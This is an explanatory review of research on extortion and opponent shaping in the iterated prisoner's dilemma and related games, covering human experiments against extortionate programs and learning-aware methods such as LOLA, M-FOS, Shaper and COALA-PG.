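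Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) later tested the two strong programs with 256 students in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew and played 500 rounds. When they knew but played 60 rounds, the programs' scores didn't differ significantly, and when they didn't know, generosity earned more at either length. The table compares the original experiment with the one condition that reversed its result, counting 10 cents as one point. The cooperation rates in the first row pool the mild and strong programs, while the scores are for the strong ones.

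| Experiment | Cooperation with extortioner | Cooperation with generous program | Extortioner's score | Generous program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues: 60 rounds, students not told | 34% | 68% | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| Wang and colleagues: 500 rounds, students told | 68% | 65% | 2.94 | 2.26 |

In the last 60 of the 500 rounds, the extortioners averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. So people can learn to yield when they have time and know their co-player is a machine. It isn't clear whether they stop caring about fairness towards a machine or just see no point in punishing one.

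A naive learner's reward doesn't include what the co-player earns, so it won't reject an unfair division to hold out for a better one. This makes it easier to extort than most people. It also spares the extortioner the refusals that make extortion unprofitable. Against a player fixed at win-stay, lose-shift, an extortioner with χ = 3 earns 0.47 per round in the game with payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0, but could earn 1 by cooperating. The human refusals prompted Chen and Fu, in *Outlearning extortioners*, to study "unbending" strategies of this kind, which resist extortion.

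### People against people

People seldom settle into extortion against each other unless something gives them an advantage. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. Without a bonus, players cooperated 55% of the time, and the nine whose play fitted a zero-determinant pattern were generous. In other pairs, a player could win an extra €10 by earning 10% more than the partner. Cooperation in these pairs was 35%, and some players' results looked like extortion. Their partners responded by defecting, but the extortioners didn't give in. The bonus made extortion worthwhile, since without it the extortioners would have earned less than the generous players.

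Unequal power has a similar effect. In one version of the game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 more powerful players extorted their co-players. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players.

Reputation can also stabilise extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a related game in which only one of the two players can extort. When the other player saw only the extortioner's last move, none of 27 would-be extortioners earned more than the mutual cooperation payoff. When the other player saw how often the extortioner had cooperated so far, 10 of 29 did, and 17 of 29 did when players submitted their strategies in advance. A visible record lets a co-player accept three cooperative moves in four and still punish anything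 less. This gives the extortioner a reason to resist constant defection, the temptation that makes extortion unstable in the ordinary game.

### When the learning rule evolves

Selection can also act on how players learn. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, modelled players who keep comparing their current move with the alternative and switch with probability

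1/(1 + e^(−β·d))

where d is how much more the alternative would have earned and β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 switching is a coin toss, and at high β the player nearly always takes the better move. Players learn over many one-shot games with β fixed. Over a much longer period those who earn more have more offspring, who inherit their β with small changes.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, β, a player's sensitivity to payoffs, rises without limit and everyone's payoff falls. In the game with payoffs 1, −1, 2 and 0, for example, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β). This probability is 50% at β = 0, 12% at β = 2 and under 1% at β = 5. The player with the higher β always earns more than its rival, so β keeps rising, until players almost always defect and earn close to 0.

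Noisy learning survives in some other games. In a snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and each prefers the outcome in which the other cooperates. An erratic player sometimes abandons the outcome it likes less, and its more sensitive co-player responds by switching too, which gives the erratic player the outcome it prefers. In one example, β stopped rising at 5.58. In a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other, the population could split into erratic and sensitive learners. Couto and colleagues also found limits on sensitivity under four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning. They also sketched a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players chose between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Depending on how much players discounted the future, sensitivity rose indefinitely, sensitivity levelled off, or the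 population split.

These players differ only in how sharply they respond to payoffs. None plans for what its co-player will learn, so the model doesn't test whether learning-aware agents would survive selection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* comes closer by letting the learner's goal evolve. Learners that pursued only their own payoff were unstable in most of the repeated games studied, and selection favoured learners that also valued the co-player's payoff. The paper also re-examined the behaviour of the 60 students who had played against programs in 2014, and found that purely selfish learning couldn't explain how they behaved when earning more meant accepting an unfair share.

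## Exact-gradient simulations: how extortion turns into cooperation

Agents that follow exact gradients can learn extortion, though they can't drift into it by chance as evolving populations do. Meulemans and colleagues found that training an agent on the rewards it collects while its co-player learns is enough to teach it extortion. They then studied what happens when agents trained this way play each other.

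### Rewards without playing

Each agent in these simulations has a memory-one policy with five parameters, one for each probability of cooperating. A parameter can be any number, and a standard function, the sigmoid, turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Two such policies determine the chances s₀ of the four outcomes in the first round. They also determine a table M that turns one round's chances into the next round's. If r₁ lists the first agent's payoffs for the four outcomes (1, −1, 2 and 0), its expected discounted reward is

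V₁ = r₁ · (s₀ + γMs₀ + γ²M²s₀ + …) = r₁ · (I − γM)⁻¹s₀

where I is the identity table, which leaves everything unchanged. The endless game reduces to inverting one 4 × 4 table. Software can differentiate the result, so nobody has to play a single round.

The learning-aware agent keeps its own parameters θ₁ fixed while a naive learner takes K gradient steps on its own reward V₂. With θ₂(k) for the learner's parameters after k steps, the agent's objective is the total reward over the learner's whole course:

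S₁(θ₁) = V₁(θ₁, θ₂(0)) + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(K))

Every θ₂(k) after the first depends on θ₁, because the learner was responding to the agent's policy. The gradient of S₁ therefore includes the effect of the agent's behaviour on what the learner learns. We call this gradient the shaping gradient, and we call the naive learner's own gradient, which omits this effect, the plain gradient.

### Learning to extort

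Trained only against naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to extort them, even when the agents started from constant defection.

A simplified case shows how the shaping gradient leads away from defection. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability q whatever happened before, and the agent cooperates with probability r after the learner has cooperated and otherwise defects. The agent then earns (2 − r)q per round and the learner earns −(1 − 2r)q. At r = 0, the learner loses 1 point each time it cooperates, and it soon stops cooperating. At r = 0.1, it loses only 0.8 points each time, so it takes 25% longer to stop. The agent still earns 1.9 points each time the learner cooperates, down from 2. By the time the learner has stopped cooperating, the agent has earned about 19% more than it would have by defecting throughout.

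The plain gradient treats q as a constant, so it includes the loss from raising r but not the gain. With the shaping gradient, r can keep rising. Once r exceeds ½, the learner benefits from cooperating, so its cooperation grows instead of shrinking.

To check how closely the learned policies match Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, Meulemans and colleagues looked for the values of χ and φ that best fitted each final policy from 64 runs. Extortion strategies fitted the learned policies well but fitted 64 random policies badly. An exact match was unlikely because the theory is for games without discounting and covers only the payoffs that the two players settle into, whereas the agents also earned rewards while the learners were still changing.

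*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a method that learned to extort. The method, M-FOS, is a network that takes both players' policies as input after each episode and outputs its own policy for the next one. Over 100 episodes against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round on the scale used here, and the learner averaged −0.14, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched back and forth between extortion and plain defection, and the learner's updates were too small to keep up with the switching.

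Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a co-player that it couldn't exploit this way. Before playing, the co-player was given M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best response to it. Against this co-player, M-FOS learned a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion and earned 1.29 per round, the same as a fixed extortioner with χ = 3 earns from a co-player that always cooperates.

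### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first trained agents against naive learners until the agents learned to extort them. They then trained two of these agents against each other, and their policies became cooperative, whereas two fixed extortioners end up defecting against each other forever.

The two results are compatible because the agents' policies are fixed only during a game. Training still changes them between games, and in this phase it follows the plain gradient. A learning-aware agent with a memory-one policy plays the same way in every episode, so when one agent's update is computed, the other shows no learning to shape. The shaping objective then reduces to the ordinary reward against a fixed policy. Each agent is now a naive learner facing an extortioner, so it gains by yielding.

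Both agents yield at the same time, though, and it isn't obvious that this works out. The extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 0.1 makes it possible to check. It cooperates with probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0 after the four outcomes. Let player X add u to each of these probabilities and player Y add v. The argument that gave the three-to-one relation now gives

s_X − 3s_Y = −10u and s_Y − 3s_X = −10v

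and solving the two equations gives the long-run payoffs

s_X = 1.25u + 3.75v and s_Y = 3.75u + 1.25v

With u = v = 0, both players earn nothing, as before. But X's payoff rises with u and Y's with v, whatever the other player does. Each player also gains three times as much from the other's concession as from its own. At u = v = 0.1, both earn ½. At u = v = 0.2, the probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, which is the generous strategy with the same factor, and both earn 1. So the players can move from mutual extortion to full cooperation, with each step raising the reward of the player who takes it.

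Real gradients may not follow this path, because they move the five probabilities at different speeds. If an agent's willingness to cooperate after a defection rises too fast, its co-player loses the incentive to cooperate. The calculation shows only that yielding benefits both players at once, so the simulation is needed to show that gradient learning reaches cooperation from there.

The same reasoning explains a training schedule that Lu and colleagues had used three years earlier. They first trained M-FOS only against naive learners, then gradually replaced the learners with other M-FOS agents. They did this because training M-FOS agents against each other from the start was unstable, and the results depended heavily on the starting point. Under the schedule, two M-FOS agents averaged 0.99 per round and mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the agents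 learned extortion by playing against naive learners, and extortion turned into cooperation once the agents faced each other.

### Two pressures in a mixed pool

The two phases can also happen at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in a mixed pool of naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Each agent's update was a weighted average of the shaping gradient against naive learners and the plain gradient against the other learning-aware agent. In 32 runs with different random starting points, the agents in mixed pools typically learned to cooperate with each other. Learning-aware agents trained without naive learners kept defecting against each other.

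Meulemans and colleagues attribute the cooperation to two opposing pressures:

- **Naive learners pull an agent away from defection and towards extortion.** The agent earns more if it rewards the learner's cooperation, but it gains nothing by giving back more than it must to keep the learner cooperating.
- **Other learning-aware agents push it away from extortion and towards cooperation.** Their policies don't change during a game, however the agent plays, so demanding the larger share from them leads to a stalemate. The agent earns more by yielding.

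Neither pressure produces cooperation by itself. The first alone turns agents into extortioners. The second produces cooperation only when an agent's co-players already reciprocate, because the plain gradient favours defection against a random player or a constant defector.

| Co-players in training | Starting policy | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | Untrained, or constant defection | Shaping | Extortion |
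| Another learning-aware agent | Extortion | Plain | Cooperation |
| Other learning-aware agents | Untrained | Plain | Mutual defection |
| Both kinds | Untrained, or near-constant defection | Both | Cooperation |

The second and third rows use the same learning rule and differ only in where the agents start, which fits LaPorte and colleagues' result that the starting strategy largely determines where a payoff gradient leads. In this simulation, "learning-aware" agents that train only on each other never use the shaping gradient. They are effectively naive learners, which usually end up defecting when they start from random play, so the failure of the unmixed groups is less surprising than it sounds. The simulation therefore doesn't show that agents able to watch each other learn would fail without naive learners in the pool.

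The agents in a mixed pool must use the same five probabilities against both kinds of co-player, which limits how far they can extort. To cooperate fully with each other, they must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, so a learner that always cooperates also earns 1 per round. The agents can still influence how quickly a learner reaches full cooperation and how much they earn from it before then.

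### Why constant defection is no longer an equilibrium

Two players that always defect are in equilibrium in the ordinary iterated game, but not in a mixed pool, because a learning-aware agent's payoff there includes what it collects from naive learners while they learn.

Consider an agent that always defects, in a pool where the other learning-aware agent does too. It could change any of its five probabilities:

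- The probabilities after CC and CD make no difference, because the agent never cooperates and so never meets these outcomes.
- Cooperating in the first round or after mutual defection costs it a point and doesn't reward anyone for cooperating.
- Cooperating occasionally after DC, when it has defected and its co-player has cooperated, costs nothing against the other defector, which never cooperates. Against naive learners it pays, for the reason given in the simplified case.

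The agent therefore gains by changing alone, however small the share of naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this numerically by calculating the gradient at mutual defection, with the probabilities confined between 0 and 1. The gradient was zero for every probability except the one after DC.

This gets the agents out of constant defection but doesn't yet make them cooperate with each other. In eight further runs, Meulemans and colleagues started both agents at a cooperation probability of about 1%. The agents quickly learned to shape naive learners, but their rewards against each other stayed low for longer. Shaping gave them no reason to open with cooperation, and two players that reward cooperation but never offer it first keep defecting against each other. However, once the other agent no longer always defected, an agent could increase its reward by opening with cooperation.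 If two extortioners have the probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, and one opens with cooperation while the other defects, the one that cooperates gains 1.25 points over the rest of the game, or about 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.95. The agents eventually became more likely to open with cooperation, and they switched to cooperating with each other fairly suddenly.

Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to slightly different policies that got naive learners to cooperate faster. The agents still cooperated fully with each other.

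### LOLA: looking one step ahead

Cooperation between learning-aware agents was known long before this explanation. Foerster and colleagues produced it with the method they called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which has no pool and no naive learners. Each agent instead imagines that its co-player is about to take one naive learning step of size η, and maximises the reward it would get after that step:

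V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

If the step is small, this is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂, the present reward plus the change that the co-player's step will bring. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Up to the second plus sign, this is the naive learner's update. The added term is a product of two factors. ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains when the co-player's parameters change, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how the agent's own parameters alter the direction in which the co-player will learn. The product is positive when changing θ₁ makes the co-player learn something that benefits the agent. (Foerster and colleagues left out one further term, which comes from the dependence of ∂V₁/∂θ₂ on θ₁.)

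In the simplified case, V₁ = (2 − r)q and V₂ = −(1 − 2r)q. Suppose the agent always defects and the co-player cooperates half the time, so r = 0 and q = ½. The naive part of the update for r is −q = −½. The added term is η × 2 × 2 = 4η, because the agent gains 2 for each unit of q and each unit of r raises the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 2. The agent therefore starts to reciprocate if it expects the co-player's learning step, η, to be larger than ⅛.

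With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round over 50 runs. In 81% of cases the agents' play was consistent with tit-for-tat. LOLA also paid for an agent whose co-player didn't use it:

| Agent | Co-player | Agent earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A naive learner would gain by switching to LOLA whether its co-player was naive or used LOLA. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order agent, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA. It earned only 0.83 against a LOLA agent, less than another LOLA agent would have, so they saw no sign of an arms race towards higher-order agents. But they tested only gradient-based rivals, and warned that a more global search might find a way to exploit LOLA. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found a way with M-FOS, which earned 1.27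 against LOLA when trained by a genetic algorithm, while LOLA earned −0.09. When trained by a standard policy-gradient method, M-FOS merely cooperated with LOLA.

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) removed this inconsistency by training update rules in which each agent's assumption about the other's next step is correct. They proved that agents with consistent rules can still move away from stable solutions of a game, as LOLA agents sometimes do. Researchers had suspected that the inconsistency caused this behaviour. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the COLA agents earned nearly the highest possible total but, unlike LOLA agents, didn't find tit-for-tat.

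### Why looking further ahead makes things worse

If looking one step ahead helps, looking further ahead ought to help more. The original approximation allowed for only one step. *DiCE* removed this limit, with a way of estimating gradients that remains correct when one differentiates repeatedly. In the version of LOLA that *DiCE* (2018) introduced, the agent makes a copy of its co-player, lets the copy take several naive learning steps in simulation, and then differentiates its own reward through all of them. For K look-ahead steps, the gradient is

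d/dθ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

Here Δ₁ is the copy's first learning step from the co-player's current parameters θ₂, Δ₂ is the next step from where the first one ended, and so on. The total derivative d/dθ₁ counts both θ₁'s direct effect on the reward and its effect on every step.

Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of agents on this gradient, again calculated exactly, with 64 random starting points and between 1 and 20 look-ahead steps. The agents cooperated when the number of steps was small but earned low rewards when it was large.

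The agents earned low rewards because each blocked the other's extortion, not because they had gone back to defecting unconditionally. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by freezing a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and training a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which showed that the policy was extortionate, since the learner would have learned to defect against a constant defector.

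Their explanation uses the two pressures from the mixed pool. The simulated copy is a naive learner that the agent can shape, which creates the pressure to extort. The pressure to yield comes from the copy's resemblance to the real co-player, whose parameters it starts with. After one or two steps the copy has changed little, so if the real co-player extorts, the agent is still optimising against an extortioner and learns to yield. After 20 steps the copy has itself yielded, so the agent is optimising against a submissive learner, and its gradient doesn't reflect its actual stalemate with the real co-player.

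If this explanation is right, adding back some of the plain gradient against the agent's real co-player should help, and it did. Meulemans and colleagues added none for one or two look-ahead steps, 25% for three, 40% for ten and 60% for 20, and the agents with long look-aheads earned more than before. Because the share varied with the number of steps, the experiment shows only that a suitable balance exists, not that any balance would work. Still, the explanation correctly predicted both what the failed agents had learned and what would help them, so this is the best evidence that the two pressures cause the cooperation.

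This evidence comes from one game, the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gains 1 point at the other's expense. If both go straight, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents tend to go straight, to teach the other player to swerve. They scored 0.94 against naive learners but averaged −85.96 against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who extort each other miss out only on the gains from cooperation, so they have time to learn to yield. In Chicken, they lose heavily for as long as neither yields, and LOLA's single step of look-ahead wasn't enough to get the agents out of the stalemate.

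### What exact gradients leave out

To calculate an exact shaping gradient, an agent needs its co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, including the step size. Agents developed by different parties would rarely have any of this. Even the plain gradient requires the co-player's policy. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which compares shaping methods, gives its naive learners the co-player's latest table of probabilities after every match and labels this privileged information.

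An agent can instead estimate the co-player's parameters from its moves. Foerster and colleagues tried this in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and pick up coins in two colours. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

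The game must also be small enough to solve. With a memory of one round there are four possible histories, and every further round multiplies that number by four, so a memory of ten rounds gives more than a million. Sequence models that read a hundred rounds are far too large for this method, as are nearly all games with movement. Because their policies are memory-one, these agents also can't work out during a game whether they are facing a naive learner or another agent like themselves.

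Exact gradients also contain no noise. An agent that learns from sampled play has to estimate from a limited number of games how its behaviour changes its co-player's learning, which is much harder to estimate than its own reward. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents averaged 0.83 per round with gradients sampled from batches of 4,000 games, compared with 0.94 with exact gradients. The version in *DiCE* cooperated with batches of 64, but *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the published DiCE code used a single fixed random seed and that results varied greatly with other seeds. In results averaged over ten seeds, the main problem was noise in the estimated second derivatives, which a LOLA agent uses to learn how to influence its co-player.

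## Sampled-play experiments with agents built to shape others

An agent that can't calculate how its behaviour changes a co-player's learning can still find out by trial and error, without access to the co-player's parameters or learning rule. It plays the same learner many times in a row while the learner keeps updating, and training then reinforces the behaviour that raised the agent's total reward over the run. Noise makes this difficult, because a single action only slightly changes what the learner learns.

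### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues set up this kind of training in 2022 as a meta-game, a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the ordinary game. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, one run goes like this:

1. A shaping agent meets a naive learner, and the two play B games in parallel for T rounds each.
2. The learner updates its weights once, using the average over all B games.
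3. The games restart. The learner remembers nothing of the earlier episode except what is now in its weights. The agent keeps its memory, so it can notice that the learner plays differently from before.
4. After M episodes, the training procedure updates the agent's weights to increase its total reward over all M episodes. The learner's weights go back to a starting point for the next run.

If the learner's update rule stays fixed, the learner is part of the environment and changes in a regular way. Shaping it is then a single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies.

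In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, B was 16, T was 10 and M was 20, so the learner updated after every 10 rounds and the agent only after 200. The agent's network played all 16 games, but in each one it received only that game's history as input. Meulemans and colleagues chose this design so that the network could also play a single game against another learning-aware agent.

### M-FOS and Shaper

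M-FOS learned extortion in the prisoner's dilemma from exact rewards, but it had to learn the Coin Game from sampled play. In the Coin Game it used two networks. One processed the games of the last episode and produced a short list of numbers, which the other took as an extra input while playing the next episode. Against a learner using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. Two PPO learners scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same pattern more generally, reporting that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners and that two M-FOS agents that train to shape each other come to reciprocate.

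In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced the two networks with a single recurrent one called Shaper. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new learner arrives. To test whether this memory was useful, they had the learner stop updating after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen learner and averaged 1.2 per round on the scale used here, while a version that lost its memory between episodes averaged 0.75.

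Khan and colleagues also found a flaw in the Coin Game. A trained agent could take every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner never learned anything. They moved to a harder game in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on a grid. When one player hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. When Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and the learner earned 21.49. Two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each. Shaper shaped the learner by controlling the supply of coins, not by extortion: it took most of the "defect" coins in the early episodes, which left the learner holding mainly "cooperate" coins.

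Shaper learned through evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a network's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that earned more reward. Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary training worked in games this long. In the grid game, M-FOS earned 15.49 with evolution strategies but 7.42 with a policy gradient. Evolution strategies use only the total reward of a run, so they don't have to work out which actions helped. A policy gradient has to assign credit to each action, and Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS's version assigned it incorrectly.

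### The COALA-PG gradient

Their own rule is called COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. Let a(b,t) be the agent's action at step t of game b, and h(b,t) the history it has read by then. The gradient of the agent's expected total reward, averaged over the B games, is

∇J = E[ Σ_b Σ_t ∇log π(a(b,t) | h(b,t)) · C(b,t) ]

where the sums cover all B games and all M × T steps. The first factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more probable. The second is the credit for the action:

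C(b,t) = (1/B) · N(b,t) + (1/B) · [L(1,t) + L(2,t) + … + L(B,t)]

N(b,t) is the reward the agent collects in game b from step t to the end of the current episode. L(b,t) is its reward in game b over all later episodes.

An ordinary policy gradient would treat the B games as separate. It would give the action a credit of N(b,t) + L(b,t) and average the results over the games. COALA-PG differs from it in three ways:

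- The credit for later episodes is an average over all B games, because the learner carries its updated weights into every one of them. The current episode's credit comes from game b alone, since the learner's weights don't change until the episode ends.
- The rule adds up the B games' contributions instead of averaging them. Each action has only about 1/B of the influence on the learner's update, and there are B times as many actions to count.
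- The rule multiplies the current episode's reward by 1/B, so that it keeps the right proportion to the later rewards.

M-FOS's policy gradient already has the first two features. It lacks the third, so it gives the current episode B times too much weight.

For example, suppose the agent cooperates once, in one game of the first episode, to reward the learner for cooperating. If the learner updated on that game alone, its probability of cooperating would rise by 1.6 percentage points. But the learner averages over 16 games, so the rise is only 0.1 percentage points. Each game has 190 rounds left after this episode, and the agent gains 2 points whenever the learner cooperates. If the change lasts, the agent gains 190 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.38 points in each game, or 6.08 points over all 16, compared with the 1 point it gave up by cooperating.

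The agent should clearly cooperate. Only COALA-PG gives cooperation a positive credit relative to defection:

| Rule | Current episode | Later episodes | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −1 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| M-FOS | −1 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| COALA-PG | −0.06 | +0.38 | +0.32 |

With a batch of 32, the gain per game falls to 0.19 and the COALA-PG credit falls to 0.16. But there are twice as many games to add up, so the total push towards cooperation is unchanged. The credit under the other two rules becomes even more negative, at −0.81. With a batch of one, all three rules give the same credit.

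Meulemans and colleagues checked this balance in the prisoner's dilemma by measuring the two parts of the gradient separately. With COALA-PG, the part from later episodes was in proportion to the part from the current episode. With the other two rules, the part from the current episode was much larger. M-FOS had still done well in the Coin Game, perhaps because an agent there can win by taking all the coins and hardly needs to shape other agents.

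COALA-PG also avoids the second derivatives that made LOLA's estimates so noisy. In the meta-game the co-player actually updates, so the agent doesn't need a model of the update, and its effect shows up in the agent's later rewards. To collect those rewards, however, the agent must play through the co-player's whole course of training. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that LOLA can get more detailed information from an accurate model of the co-player, if one is available.

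### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

The agents were small Hawk networks, a recurrent design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the history. The naive learners had the same design but took only the current episode as input. Meulemans and colleagues chose each method's training settings using three random seeds, then ran five new seeds for the results.

In the first experiment, agents trained only against naive learners. The COALA-PG agents learned to extort them and earned considerably more than agents trained with the other rules. Early in a run, the COALA-PG agents got the learners to defect less, and towards the end they exploited this cooperation. That timing makes sense, since near the end of a run few episodes remain in which the agents could benefit from better behaviour by the learner. Because their behaviour changed during the run, the agents didn't hold to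 one fixed ratio of payoffs, unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners. Agents trained with M-FOS's rule or the ordinary policy gradient defected from the start.

In each run, each of the four learning-aware agents in the mixed pool met a naive learner with probability 75% and otherwise one of the other three agents. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while still extorting the naive learners, as in the exact-gradient simulations. Unlike the memory-one agents in those simulations, they could work out from the history which kind of co-player they were facing. With M-FOS's rule or the ordinary policy gradient, the whole group ended up defecting.

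COALA-PG agents also defected when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the pool. This is stronger evidence than the same result with exact gradients, because each agent read up to 200 rounds and could have learned to reward its co-player for changing course. Still, untrained agents don't respond to rewards within a run, so at the start of training neither can shape the other. Naive learners respond from the start because their updates are built into the meta-game.

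In another experiment, a COALA-PG agent trained with an M-FOS agent and naive learners. The two learning-aware agents came to cooperate and earned almost the same reward, 0.850 and 0.853 per round. M-FOS agents defect with each other, so one agent with the corrected rule was enough to get an M-FOS agent to cooperate.

M-FOS's rule had earlier succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, but that success relied on exact rewards and a shrinking share of naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published code and applied it to their own networks, with sampled play and a fixed share of naive learners, so its failure here doesn't contradict the earlier result. The DiCE version of LOLA did work with the new networks and gave the same results as with exact gradients, but it still needed access to the co-player's parameters.

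The agents never received a label identifying their co-player, but the training procedure used this information to choose a formula. It applied COALA-PG to runs against naive learners and an ordinary policy gradient to those against other learning-aware agents. The ordinary policy gradient is correct in the second case because those co-players don't update between episodes and the parallel games don't affect each other. A developer who didn't know which co-players were learning wouldn't know which formula to apply.

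The cooperation result comes from one group and only five seeds, so it needs independent support. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reproduced the extortion but not the cooperation in a mixed pool.

### CleanUp-lite

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent tests. Like Gathering and Wolfpack, it is a sequential social dilemma, where cooperating takes more than a single move.

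Two players move around a grid of 5 × 4 cells with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. A player earns 1 point for each apple it picks. Dirt builds up in the river, with a 35% chance of a new patch at each step, and apples grow only if the river is fairly clean. The chance of a new apple is

1 − min(1, P/3)

where P is the number of dirty cells. An apple is therefore certain to appear when the river is clean, has a one in three chance with two dirty cells, and can't appear with three or more. (New apples and new dirt also need a free cell.) The game starts with three dirty cells and no apples, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans.

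A player cleans a cell by moving onto it, which earns no reward. To keep the river clean, someone has to remove a patch about every three steps, and a player at the river can't pick apples, so each player would rather stay in the orchard while the other cleans. A player can also "zap" a co-player up to two cells away, with a 90% chance of freezing it for five steps.

Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners earned more than agents trained with the other rules. They got the learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the agents did. As a result, the river was cleaner and more apples grew. The work was split unequally, but less so than with the other rules.

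The naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the other methods. The COALA-PG agents took advantage of them, but there were more apples to share. This doesn't show that the learners did better than they would have without a shaping agent. Khan and colleagues did make that comparison, and the result depended on the game. In their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners earned almost four times as much with Shaper as with each other. In the Coin Game, they lost 3.35 points per episode with Shaper but roughly broke even with each other. Shaping seems to help the learner when the agent needs its cooperation to produce something, and to hurt it when the agent can profit by taking what the learner would have had.

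In a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents earned more from playing each other than agents with the other rules did. They divided the cleaning more fairly, kept the river cleaner and zapped less often as training went on. They also zapped less than in the experiment with naive learners only, which Meulemans and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents were shaping each other.

In CleanUp-lite, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learners started as copies of the current learning-aware agents, because a beginner would take too long to learn the game within one run. Each run had five episodes, so only four of the learners' updates could affect the agent's reward. This setup is close to LOLA, where each agent considers a few learning steps by a copy of its co-player. Meulemans and colleagues prove that COALA-PG pursues nearly the same objective as LOLA if the learners start as copies of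 the other agents and the agent ignores earlier episodes. The match isn't exact here because the agents could remember earlier episodes. But the learners' resemblance to the other agents may have contributed as much to cooperation as the presence of naive learners in the pool.

### What this kind of training requires

All these methods assign some agents in advance to be naive learners that update quickly, and others to be slower learners that observe them. Weis and colleagues object to this strict separation. Agents from different developers wouldn't divide into these two groups, and a co-player that changed its learning rule would no longer be a predictable part of the environment. The naive learners also exist only for the other agents' benefit, since the training procedure discards what they learn after every run.

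Shaping also takes a great deal of play. In the mixed pool for the prisoner's dilemma, each update of an agent used 128 runs, about 96 of them against naive learners. Over 3,000 updates, naive learners went through about 288,000 courses of learning against the agent, from only ten different starting points. The agent played about 1.2 billion rounds in total, in a game with two moves. The histories get longer as the learner's task gets harder. In CleanUp-lite, a run against naive learners lasted 100 episodes of 64 steps, so the agent's network had to carry information across 6,400 steps.

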